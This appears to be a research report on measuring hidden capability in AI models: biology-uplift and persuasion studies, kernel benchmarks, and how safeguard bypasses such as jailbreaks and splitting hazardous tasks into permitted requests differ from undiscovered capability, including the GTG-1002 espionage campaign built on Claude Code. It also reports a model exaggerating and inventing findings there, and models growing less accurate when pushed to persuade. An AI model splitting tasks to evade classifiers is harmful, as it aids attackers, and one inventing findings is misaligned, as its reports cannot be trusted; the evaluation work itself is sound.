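All of these tests take place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps people do physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other half could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so refusals caused by classifiers didn't affect the comparison.

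The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks that together model a way of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This is consistent with a large reduction in success, no effect, or a success rate about 2.6 times as high.

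The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is evidence against the very large benefit the team planned for, but it is only weak evidence for or against a moderate one.

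Other outcomes suggested a benefit. In cell culture, the easiest of the three core tasks, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

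The researchers chose models for the trial that had done well on biology benchmarks. The way people used the models may explain part of the gap between those scores and the small observed benefit. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the relevant details, while a novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next, or whether an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although some tasks depended on judging how something looked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

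Participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. AISI's hacking tests allowed 50 million for a single attempt, though an agent's total includes a lot of rereading. But participants who used the models heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

The trial compared people who had a model with people who didn't, so it can't measure headroom. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case or the effect of added tools and harnesses. Headroom depends on the most successful users, so an average novice's difficulties don't reduce it. But a developer can't use a high test score, or a further rise in that score, to predict how much an untrained person will gain from the model.

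### What makes a model more persuasive

Persuasion studies come closer to separating the effects of a model's setup from the effects of its weights. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final agreement between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

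| Change | Does the model writing the replies keep its weights? | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message | Yes | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | Yes | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, in open-weight models | Yes | 2.3 |
| The same choice of replies, in developers' own finished models | Yes | 0.6 |
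| Fine-tuning open-weight models on persuasive conversations | No | 0.3 (not significant) |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | No | 3.5 |
| Ten times as much training compute | No | 1.6 |

The basic prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Adding an instruction to use facts and evidence raised the average effect by 27%, from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Some prompts based on well-known theories of persuasion did worse than the basic one. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

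The paper's summary attributes gains of up to 51% to post-training, which normally means further training of a finished model. But one of its post-training methods leaves the conversational model unchanged. At each turn, that model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, called a reward model, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This method is a form of repeated attempts with a verifier, so it counts as headroom under the definition used for hacking. The method raised the small Llama3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of an older version of GPT-4o.

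Hackenburg and colleagues used a large dataset, 56,283 earlier conversations with real people, to train the verifier. It could predict whether a reply would persuade someone but could not confirm it. Using it to choose among replies improved developers' finished models only a little, possibly because those models' replies varied less. The researchers thought the gain could be larger if the verifier also chose between replies written under different prompts.

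The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in open-weight models.

False claims don't seem to have caused the gain. When the researchers told Llama3.1-405B to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. More likely, people are persuaded by the number of claims, and models make more errors when they produce many claims quickly. A public-health campaign would count the loss of accuracy as a failure, but a fraudster might not care.

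### AI compared with expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using the fact-based strategy that had worked best in 2025. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

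In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and talking to a canvasser by about 7 pence.

These comparisons measure AI against humans. The preprint compared AI setups only once, when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typical speed and length, about 90 seconds and 50 words per reply. The AI usually replied almost instantly, with an average of 294 words. Under the limit, it was 4.2 points less persuasive and only matched the debaters, who had by then received coaching. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A tester who imposed such a limit would have missed about 30% of the effect. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

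The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the average shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Nearly all the comparisons between setups measure opinions right after a conversation, and the advantage of one setup over another may fade too.

### METR's kernel study

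The clearest example of a low first estimate in AI research involves kernels, small programs that carry out an AI model's calculations on a graphics chip. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run. In each KernelBench task, a model receives a working program and must write kernels that produce the same output faster.

In the original tests, the best programs from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 ran on average 1.05 times as fast as the programs supplied, which cut running time by about 5%. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports 1.81 times for the same three models in a new harness, a cut of about 45%. The earlier result was slower than that of torch.compile, a standard tool that speeds up such programs automatically, so a reader could have concluded that the models added nothing useful.

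METR's harness ran eight attempts at a time. Whenever one finished, the harness started a new attempt from an earlier result, chosen according to its speed. Most models made 300 attempts at each problem, and the more expensive o1 made 40. The harness also provided documentation for two specialised programming languages. METR spent about four weeks of engineering time on the project and up to $35 per problem, compared with about $1 or less per problem in the original tests.

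METR credits the improvement mainly to the harness and better prompts, but it raised spending at the same time and didn't report the separate effects. Results were still improving after 200 to 300 attempts, so even the new figure was a lower bound. METR also removed 45 tasks from the test, added 14 harder ones and measured speed more reliably. Many of the removed tasks were unrealistically easy to speed up, so removing them probably lowered the new score, but the changes still make the comparison less exact.

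The 1.05 figure came from a benchmark whose creators were mainly interested in whether the programs were correct. Although it wasn't a developer's pre-release estimate, a developer that relied on a similar low-effort test would have made the same mistake.

No 2026 study appears to have repeated METR's comparison with newer models. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, a different system from METR's KernelAgent, produced kernels that ran 2.02 times as fast as those from its earlier version. This speedup counts as headroom only if both versions used the same model. Cursor, a coding software company, says that its group of agents achieved an average speedup of 38% on 235 kernel problems after three weeks of work. That figure is for a complete system.

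Kernel writing is also only a small part of AI research, and one that suits repeated attempts. In RE-Bench, an earlier test of seven open-ended research tasks, METR found that the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but slightly lower when both had eight. The agents spent their time on repeated attempts and gained less from extra hours than people did. Newer models may do better with more time, but this result is a reason not to assume the same gain in AI research generally as in kernel writing.

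### How the fields compare

The gains in the table are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly across rows.

| Field | Wait for a result | Quality of the check | Cost of an attempt | A gain with the model held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | Seconds | Exact | About $10 for a long run | GPT-4o solved 31%, then 84%, with one attempt |
| Kernel writing | As long as the program takes to run | Good, but open to shortcuts | Up to $35 for hundreds of attempts | Speedup rose from 1.05 to 1.81 times |
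| Biology questions | Little, once the model has answered | Exact for some tasks, otherwise an expert's answer key | Mostly computing | Accuracy on sequence questions rose from 52.5% to 63.8% |
| Laboratory biology | Often days | Physical measurement | Materials, equipment and labour | No same-model comparison |
| Persuasion | About ten minutes | Noisy, because people differ | A participant's time | Shift in opinion rose from 8.3 to 10.6 points |

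The largest gains come from the two fields where a program can check the result, which fits the idea that a better setup helps more when feedback is fast and reliable. But both gains were measured against very weak setups, one with a short memory and the other with a tiny budget, and that could explain much of the difference.

Formal mathematics is a useful test case because software can verify a proof with certainty. *AutoformBench* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5 on 341 proof tasks in two harnesses with the same spending limit. The model solved 211 tasks in a common agent loop and 218 in Claude Code, a difference that could easily be chance. Even with an exact verifier, changing the harness may bring little gain if both harnesses already use the verifier well.

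Even automatic checks need correcting. METR threw out one impossibly fast kernel, which had probably reused the correct answer that the original program left in memory. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later enlarged many of the problems, because some had taken only hundredths of a millisecond, too little to distinguish a good kernel from a basic one. In biology, Laurent and colleagues wrote programs that check a proposed DNA design by simulation, but they caution that the outcomes of real research can be hard or impossible to verify. To produce the 50 data-analysis tasks on which *Speak to a Protein* scored 78.5%, experts had to remove or rewrite ambiguous questions in a larger set and correct wrong answers in its key.

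Some improvements don't need a verifier at the moment of use. A literature search supplies a missing fact whether or not anything checks the answer, and the fact-based prompt works without telling the model if it is winning the argument. These gains carry over to slow and ambiguous fields more easily than repeated attempts do. Somebody still has to discover which prompt works, and in persuasion that is expensive. To compare two prompts, a researcher needs roughly

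*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

conversations for each prompt, where δ is the true difference between them and σ is the standard deviation of people's responses. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is 20 points, an invented but plausible value, detecting a 2.3-point difference takes about 1,200 conversations per prompt. At nine minutes each, that is about 180 hours of participants' time. A hacking agent's developer can often learn something from a single run.

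A laboratory comparison would take far more work. If 6.6% of novices succeed with a plain model and a better harness would double that to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is four times as many per group as Hong and colleagues had. Each person would attend 39 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 50,000 laboratory hours per group.

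## Safeguard bypass and undiscovered capability

When a user gets a released model to do something hazardous that it didn't do in its developer's tests, the user may have found a better setup that brought out a capability the testers missed, bypassed a safeguard on a capability the model was already known to have, or done both.

### Capability and access

A model is capable of a task if it can do it under at least one setup. Access is whether the released product will do the task for a particular user, and it depends on three kinds of safeguard. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model declines certain requests. Classifiers are separate programs that check conversations and can block them. The third kind is rules about who may use which version.

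GPT-6 Astra illustrates each combination. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the widely released version reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tasks the model failed.

| | The product accepts the request | The product refuses it |
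|---|---|---|
| Some setup gets the model to do the task | Reviewing code and patching its flaws | Writing a proof-of-concept exploit for an ordinary customer |
| No known setup does | Predicting accurately how mutations change a certain protein | Attacking the hardest targets in Irregular's tests |

Astra's normal version attempted the protein task and scored 0.40, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 0.60. A helpful-only version scored 0.35, so refusals don't explain the failure. Astra solved none of the seven challenges at Irregular's hardest level, Elite, and the public version would presumably refuse to try them.

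A better setup moves a task from the bottom row to the top, and a safeguard bypass moves it from the right column to the left. Only moves to the top row count as headroom. A task's place in the bottom row is always provisional, because test results set only a lower bound on what a model can do.

### How refusals lower a score

Most tests mark a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy *a*, a tester can report any of three scores:

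*refusals count as wrong* = (1 − *r*) × *a*

*refusals left out* = *a*

*refusals count as right* = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r*

OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The model scored 63.33% with refusals counted as wrong and 90.00% with refusals and evasive answers counted as right, which corresponds to 38 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 16 refusals or evasions. Leaving out those 16 would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's indicative threshold was 80%, so whether the model crossed it depended on how refusals and evasions were scored.

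Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper bound on what the model would score in that setup if it answered every question. This bound is useful when it is low. On a test of correcting published laboratory protocols, counting refusals as correct raised Astra's score only from 41.36% to 45.37%, still below the threshold of 54%. The bound is less informative for a model that refuses often, since one that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores mostly to its safety training. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excluded refusals instead. That gives a fair estimate only if the refused questions are about as hard as the others, and a model may refuse the most hazardous questions, which could also be the hardest.

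### Testing without safeguards

Testers can avoid much of this guesswork by removing the safeguards. Switching off a classifier leaves the weights unchanged, and SecureBio ran its capability tests of Astra with the classifier off. To remove refusals that come from the weights, testers need a helpful-only model.

A helpful-only model isn't a perfect substitute for the released one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that refusals tended to lower scores in its expert trials and some automated biology tests, so it took several scores from a helpful-only version made earlier in training. That version still occasionally refused or did poorly on hazardous biology tasks. Experts who worked with it also found scaling errors and invented figures, which Anthropic thinks may be more common in that version than in the final model. OpenAI's helpful-only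 Astra did worse than the normal version on the protein task but slightly better on two other biology tests. A tester who can run both versions should therefore use the higher score.

If testers leave the safeguards on and don't account for refusals, a later bypass looks like the discovery of a new capability. Suppose OpenAI had published only Astra's 63% score on the 60 questions. A user who got past the refusals and raised the model's score to 86% would seem to have found 23 percentage points of new capability, even though the model had the knowledge all along. The published score would also have wrongly placed the model below the threshold.

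### Separating the two effects

A developer can find out which explanation is right with three comparisons:

1. Run the same hazardous tasks in the original harness with refusals removed.
2. Run harmless tasks of equal difficulty in that harness, on both the released model and the version without refusals.
3. Keep refusals removed and change only the harness.

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports before release that a model solves 20% of a set of hazardous tasks. A year later, a user with a new harness and a way past the safeguards reports that it solves 62% of them.

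| Run (all figures invented) | Hazardous tasks | Harmless tasks of equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, testers' harness | 20% | 50% |
| Refusals removed, testers' harness | 48% | 49% |
| Refusals removed, user's harness | 70% | 71% |
| Released model with a bypass, user's harness | 62% | not run |

Removing refusals raises the score on hazardous tasks from 20% to 48% with the same harness, so the safeguards had hidden 28 percentage points. Results on harmless tasks support this reading, because the released model solves 50% of them, close to the 48% it reaches on hazardous tasks without refusals. The helpful-only version solves 49% of the harmless tasks, so the extra training that removed its refusals doesn't seem to have changed its general skill.

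Changing the harness then raises the score by 22 points, from 48% to 70%. The user reached only 62%, so the bypass lowered the score by 8 points. The total rise of 42 points is 28 + 22 − 8. The headroom is 22 points, measured from the 48% that the developer should have reported.

If the score without refusals had been 62% in both harnesses, a bypass would explain the whole rise. If it had been 20% in the testers' harness and 62% in the user's, the whole rise would come from undiscovered capability. The third comparison uses a version without refusals because a new harness can also change how often the released model refuses.

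It is hard to establish that harmless and hazardous tasks are equally difficult, especially in biology, where a hazardous procedure may have no close harmless equivalent. Outsiders also rarely have access to a helpful-only version of a closed model, but they can run the harmless tasks on the released product in both harnesses. A large gain on those tasks shows that the new harness adds skill, but not how much of the reported rise on hazardous tasks came from bypassing safeguards.

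### The jailbreak tax

The 8-point loss in the invented table has a name. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model past its safeguards, and the resulting loss of accuracy is the jailbreak tax. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define it as

*jailbreak tax* = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

where *B* is the model's accuracy without refusals and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a bypass. Since *J* leaves out the attempts that still end in refusal, the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from the success of the bypass.

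Measuring how much a bypass reduces a model's accuracy on real hazards would require experts to judge whether dangerous instructions work. Nikolić and colleagues instead made models treat harmless questions as forbidden. They trained or instructed Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions in mathematics or biology, then compared accuracy before and after each of eight bypass methods. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school arithmetic problems to mention alarming subjects, which triggered the model's existing refusals. As a control, they reworded the same problems to mention unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects. The two versions are equally difficult because they require the same arithmetic.

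Depending on the method, the tax ranged from almost nothing to a 92% loss of accuracy in mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 93.9% of the school arithmetic problems, so a 91% tax would leave it solving about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest loss was 26%. A method's success at getting answers didn't predict how good the answers were. Larger Llama models didn't have a lower tax, and harder mathematics didn't consistently raise it.

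*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by Anthropic staff, found that safeguard bypasses reduce capability less as models improve. The study tested 28 bypasses on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. The least damaging attack the paper highlights reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%.

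Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Nikolić and colleagues compared models of different sizes within one 2024 family. Zhu and colleagues compared models from several generations, got most of their bypasses from experienced testers, and kept the best result from ten ways of asking each question, as a determined user would. Part of the improvement may come from the setup, since they report results at the longest thinking setting only for Opus 4.6.

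Bypassing a model's safeguards may still reduce its performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, a subset of the bypasses reduced its performance by an average of 40%. On multiple-choice questions, the loss was also greater where reasoning mattered more, although five question sets are too few to establish a pattern. Hacking usually involves long chains of reasoning and action, so the 7.7% figure probably understates the loss there. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on this loss for protection. Attackers can choose the bypass that reduces performance least, so an average over 28 methods overstates the loss for a careful attacker.

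A score obtained through a bypass therefore probably understates the model's capability. A bypass is also unlikely to give the model new skills. If a user with a bypass clearly outscores a well-tested helpful-only version, it is probably because the user had a better setup or the helpful-only version was weaker than the released one.

### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic limits direct access to people and organisations it has vetted. Any difference in their results on the same task in the same setup comes from the safeguards.

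On most interfaces, when Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic found that the classifiers consistently flagged requests across all its tests of hacking capability, so Fable scored nearly the same as Opus 4.8. An outsider who ran those tests on Fable would get plausible scores that mostly reflected Opus 4.8's capability, and might see no refusals or other signs that the scores were too low.

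Anthropic avoided this mistake by testing Mythos with all safeguards off. In one test, the model tried to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, with some of the browser's usual defences absent. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. If someone bypassed Fable's classifiers and got similar results, they would have unlocked a capability that Anthropic had already reported.

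The same document reports that Mythos reached an average of 11.80 of the 16 milestones toward a full exploit in ExploitBench. The average rose to 12.61 when the harness told the model to keep going each time it stopped early. The weights and safeguards were the same in both conditions, so this small gain came from the setup.

### Astra's restricted release

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity based on what the model could do, then restricted what most customers could get from it. According to Fortune (2026), only a handful of partners would receive its most advanced hacking capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that its published results reflect access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, and "not the default production configuration". If an ordinary customer can't reproduce those results, that doesn't show that OpenAI overstated them.

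OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get past a model's refusals on hacking, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws. Someone who tested only the public versions on forbidden tasks could therefore conclude that Astra was the weaker hacker.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also stop permitted work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. These interruptions can lower benchmark scores on harmless tasks, so a tester who uses such tasks as a comparison needs to check whether a safeguard interrupted any of them.

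### A harness and a bypass together

An espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 combined an agent harness with a safeguard bypass. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

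The attackers had built a harness around Claude Code that kept track of each attack, passed tasks to several copies of the model and combined their results. It mostly used freely available security tools. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its claims.

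The attackers needed both a way past the model's refusals and a harness that let it manage attacks lasting for days. They got past the refusals partly because each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic didn't publish a controlled comparison, so we can't tell from this case how much the bypass and the harness each contributed. Running a helpful-only version of the same model on a simulated network, in both a plain harness and a copy of the attackers' harness, could separate the two effects.

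### Hazardous tasks in harmless-looking parts

A harness that divides a large job into small tasks can help a model work reliably, but it can also hide the job's purpose from the model and its classifiers. These effects can be separated by also testing a version of the model without refusals. If dividing the job still raises that version's score, the harness is helping the model do the work. Dividing the job worked as a bypass if it raises the score only when the safeguards are on.

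Trajectory Labs, a firm that tested Fable 5.1's safeguards for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours on tasks that required reproducing exploits for publicly known flaws. It reported 11 possible failures of the safeguards. Anthropic judged one of them to be permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall goal. Six of these ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the four that produced one, a second, less capable model had to supply the critical steps.

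Two models and the people who divided the tasks produced the successful exploits, so they can't all count as Fable's capability. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable's help. Testing this would require running the weaker model alone. Suppose it solved 10% of a set of tasks alone and 30% with parts from the stronger model, while the stronger model solved 80% when given whole tasks with its safeguards off. Splitting the tasks would then have raised the user's success rate by 20 points, and the safeguards would still be blocking another 50. If Anthropic is right, the weaker model would score about the same with or without the stronger model's parts.

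Splitting a task across requests is difficult to prevent because honest users may also need each part. A classifier that checks only one request can't detect a plan spread over many conversations. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it now monitors more context for users it considers high-risk. This may catch more split tasks, but not if the user takes the other parts to a different company's model.

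### Repairing the safeguard or revising the estimate

If a safeguard bypass explains a surprising result, the developer needs to repair the safeguard but can keep a capability estimate made without refusals. If a better setup explains the result, the developer needs to revise the estimate and reconsider every protection that depended on it.

If a developer mistakes undiscovered capability for a safeguard bypass, its capability estimate stays too low. It might block the user's method, but approved customers, employees and anyone who stole the weights could still use the newly found skill. The model could also use it without a malicious user, which is why OpenAI requires protections for Critical models against unauthorised actions by the model itself. A developer that mistakes a bypass for new capability raises an estimate that was already correct and leaves the bypass open. The capability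 estimate matters even more when a developer releases a model's weights, because it can't repair the safeguards in copies that people have already downloaded.

Astra's rating changed without any safeguard bypass. OpenAI issued its August warning, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after new internal tests. It assigned the Critical rating on 1 September after further tests, having delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. After the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, Anthropic restricted access by banning the accounts involved and improving its classifiers. But the company also described the campaign as an escalation from attacks it had reported earlier that year, which people had still directed. That escalation was evidence about the model's capability, which account bans could not address.

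A revised estimate can also change which repairs are urgent. Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. The first factor depends on the model's capability, so if a better harness makes the model much more useful to attackers, a bypass that the developer rated as minor may become serious.

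## How much headroom testing leaves

Published gains from better setups range from zero to 85 percentage points, but many of these figures don't measure how far pre-release estimates fall short. Most of the largest gains started from setups that a careful tester wouldn't rely on.

### Grading the evidence

Measuring headroom requires comparing two scores for the same weights. XBOW kept its harness and changed the model, so its result measures progress from one model to the next. AISLE's comparison of its own system with Mythos doesn't measure headroom either, because both the model and the harness differed.

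To measure the headroom that testing leaves, a comparison has to keep the weights fixed and start from a score that the developer or its appointed tester took seriously as an estimate of the model's ability. Meta, not OpenAI, produced GPT-4 Turbo's low scores in CyberSecEval 2, so Naptime's improvement on them is weak evidence about what OpenAI's own testers missed.

The table below uses four grades:

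- strong, if the weights stayed the same and the starting score was a tester's serious estimate for that model;
- moderate, if the weights stayed the same and the starting setup was a common standard with known limits;
- weak, if the weights stayed the same but the starting setup was poor, or much of the gain came from repetition or from expertise written into the software;
- none, if the weights changed.

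| Result | Starting score | Later score | What changed | Evidence of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, software time horizon (METR) | METR's usual estimates | No significant change | Harness | Strong |
| ChatGPT agent, one cyber-range scenario (OpenAI) | 0 of 16 attempts | 1 of 30 attempts | More attempts | Strong, but could be chance |
| Leading models, hacking time horizon (AISI) | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 20 times the tokens | Moderate |
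| Six models, FrontierMath (McFadyen and colleagues) | Score at 1 million tokens | 11.7 points higher | 10 times the tokens | Moderate |
| Six models, SWE-Bench Pro (McFadyen and colleagues) | Score at 16 million tokens | 0.3 points higher | Nearly twice the tokens | Moderate |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort (ARC Prize) | 62.7% | 98.6% | Memory between turns | Moderate |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF (Turtayev and colleagues) | 31% | 84% | Prompt and agent loop | Weak |
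| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows (Glazunov and Brand) | 0.02 | 0.71 | Tools and reasoning | Weak |
| Sonnet 4, simulated networks (Singer and colleagues) | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 | Hand-written attack software | Weak |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, InterCode-CTF (Wei and colleagues) | 58% | Over 81% | Mostly repeated attempts | Weak |
| Three models, kernel speed (METR) | 1.05 times | 1.81 times | Harness and spending | Weak |
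| GPT-5 and earlier models on XBOW's platform (de Moor and Ziegler) | 55% | 79% | Model | None |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones (AISI) | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Newer version of the weights | None |

All the weak comparisons show large gains, while neither of the strong ones shows a clear gain. A poor setup leaves more to improve, and researchers probably publish large gains more readily than null results. But there are only two strong comparisons, and neither measured the effect of a much larger token budget on long hacking tasks, where the moderate evidence shows a large gain.

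A model can also have a lot of headroom left even when one change adds little. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the token budget added 0.3 points, but McFadyen and colleagues found that letting the models submit more than one answer added 14.4 points. The models tended to keep a correct answer once they found it, so a user could take the last one submitted.

Comparisons are more reliable when both scores come from the same runs, as in a cumulative success curve, because luck can differ between separate runs. *Beyond Success Rate* didn't tell agents their token or cost limits, so that they wouldn't adjust their behaviour to the budget. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a study of agents that build circuit simulations, checked whether a stated budget matters, and found that the enforced limit had held the agent back. When the researchers doubled that limit but left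 the old figure in the instructions, the agent passed 4 of 4 runs, compared with 1 of 8 before on the same two tasks.

### Floors, ceilings and multiples

In the main part of the same study, an agent running the model Flash-Next passed 1 of 48 runs with a budget of 115,000 output tokens and 32 of 62 with 230,000. Doubling the budget multiplied the success rate by about 25, mainly because the starting rate was almost zero. With the smaller budget, the agent had been running out of tokens before it wrote anything.

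Points mislead near the top of a scale. Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine points but removes nine-tenths of the failures. Statisticians often compare such changes in log-odds:

*log-odds* = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the success rate. The odds are the number of successes per failure, and adding one to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Change in success rate | Points | Multiple | Gain in log-odds |
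|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit simulations, 2.1% to 51.6% | 49.5 | 25 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, 30.6% to 83.5% | 52.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Invented example, 90% to 99% | 9 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

GPT-4o gained slightly more points than Flash-Next but much less in log-odds. Its log-odds gain was only as large as that of the nine-point rise in the invented example.

Log-odds are sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. If Flash-Next had passed two of the 48 runs instead of one, its gain would have been 3.2 instead of 3.9. A starting score of exactly zero makes the gain infinite. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold still needs the success rate, because a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is a large gain in log-odds but may make no practical difference.

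A test that has become too easy cannot measure headroom at all. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR researcher accepted that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was too long for METR's tasks to measure accurately.

A better harness may also save money without raising the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran two coding models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most eight points between harnesses, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the cheaper harness, even though the scores would show almost no headroom.

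### Compute-equivalent gain

Points on a mathematics test and points on a hacking test aren't the same unit. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed converting both into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score once it has an enhancement, such as a new prompting method. Let *C*′ be the compute that would have produced the same score without the enhancement, with both models trained as efficiently as possible. Then

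*compute-equivalent gain* = *C*′ / *C*

Researchers rarely have a plain model that matches the enhanced score exactly, so they often have to interpolate. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and multiplying compute by *R* adds *S* points, then an enhancement that adds *G* points has a compute-equivalent gain of

*R*^(*G*/*S*)

In one case, a verifier picks the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. Training the verifier to judge each step, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by about 8 points. Training the underlying model with about 200 times as much compute raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. By logarithmic interpolation, the better verifier was therefore equivalent to about 8 times as much training compute (200^(8/20)).

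In the review's summary, most enhancements gave a gain above 5 and some above 20, but individual results varied far more. A model fine-tuned to use tools gained over 20 on factual and mathematical questions but nothing on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

Several of the cases changed only the setup:

- Worked examples in the prompt gave a gain of over 26 on one set of language tasks and about 2 on two others.
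- Chain-of-thought prompts gave about 9 on school mathematics. The gains were smaller with more recent models.
- An agent that searched through possible actions gave over 10 on programming exercises, because GPT-3.5 in the agent beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. The agent used about 80 times as much computation per exercise.

Most of these estimates are lower bounds, because in each case a small enhanced model beat a larger unenhanced one by an unknown margin. They also cover only models from 2023 or earlier, so they are of limited use for judging current systems.

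The measure is unreliable where extra training barely helps. If 200 times the compute had added only 2 points in the verifier example, the same 8-point improvement would count as a gain of 200⁴, or 1.6 billion. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics test, and called some of their estimates implausibly high. The measure also can't be used for tasks that a plain model can't do at all, which include many of the tasks agents are built for.

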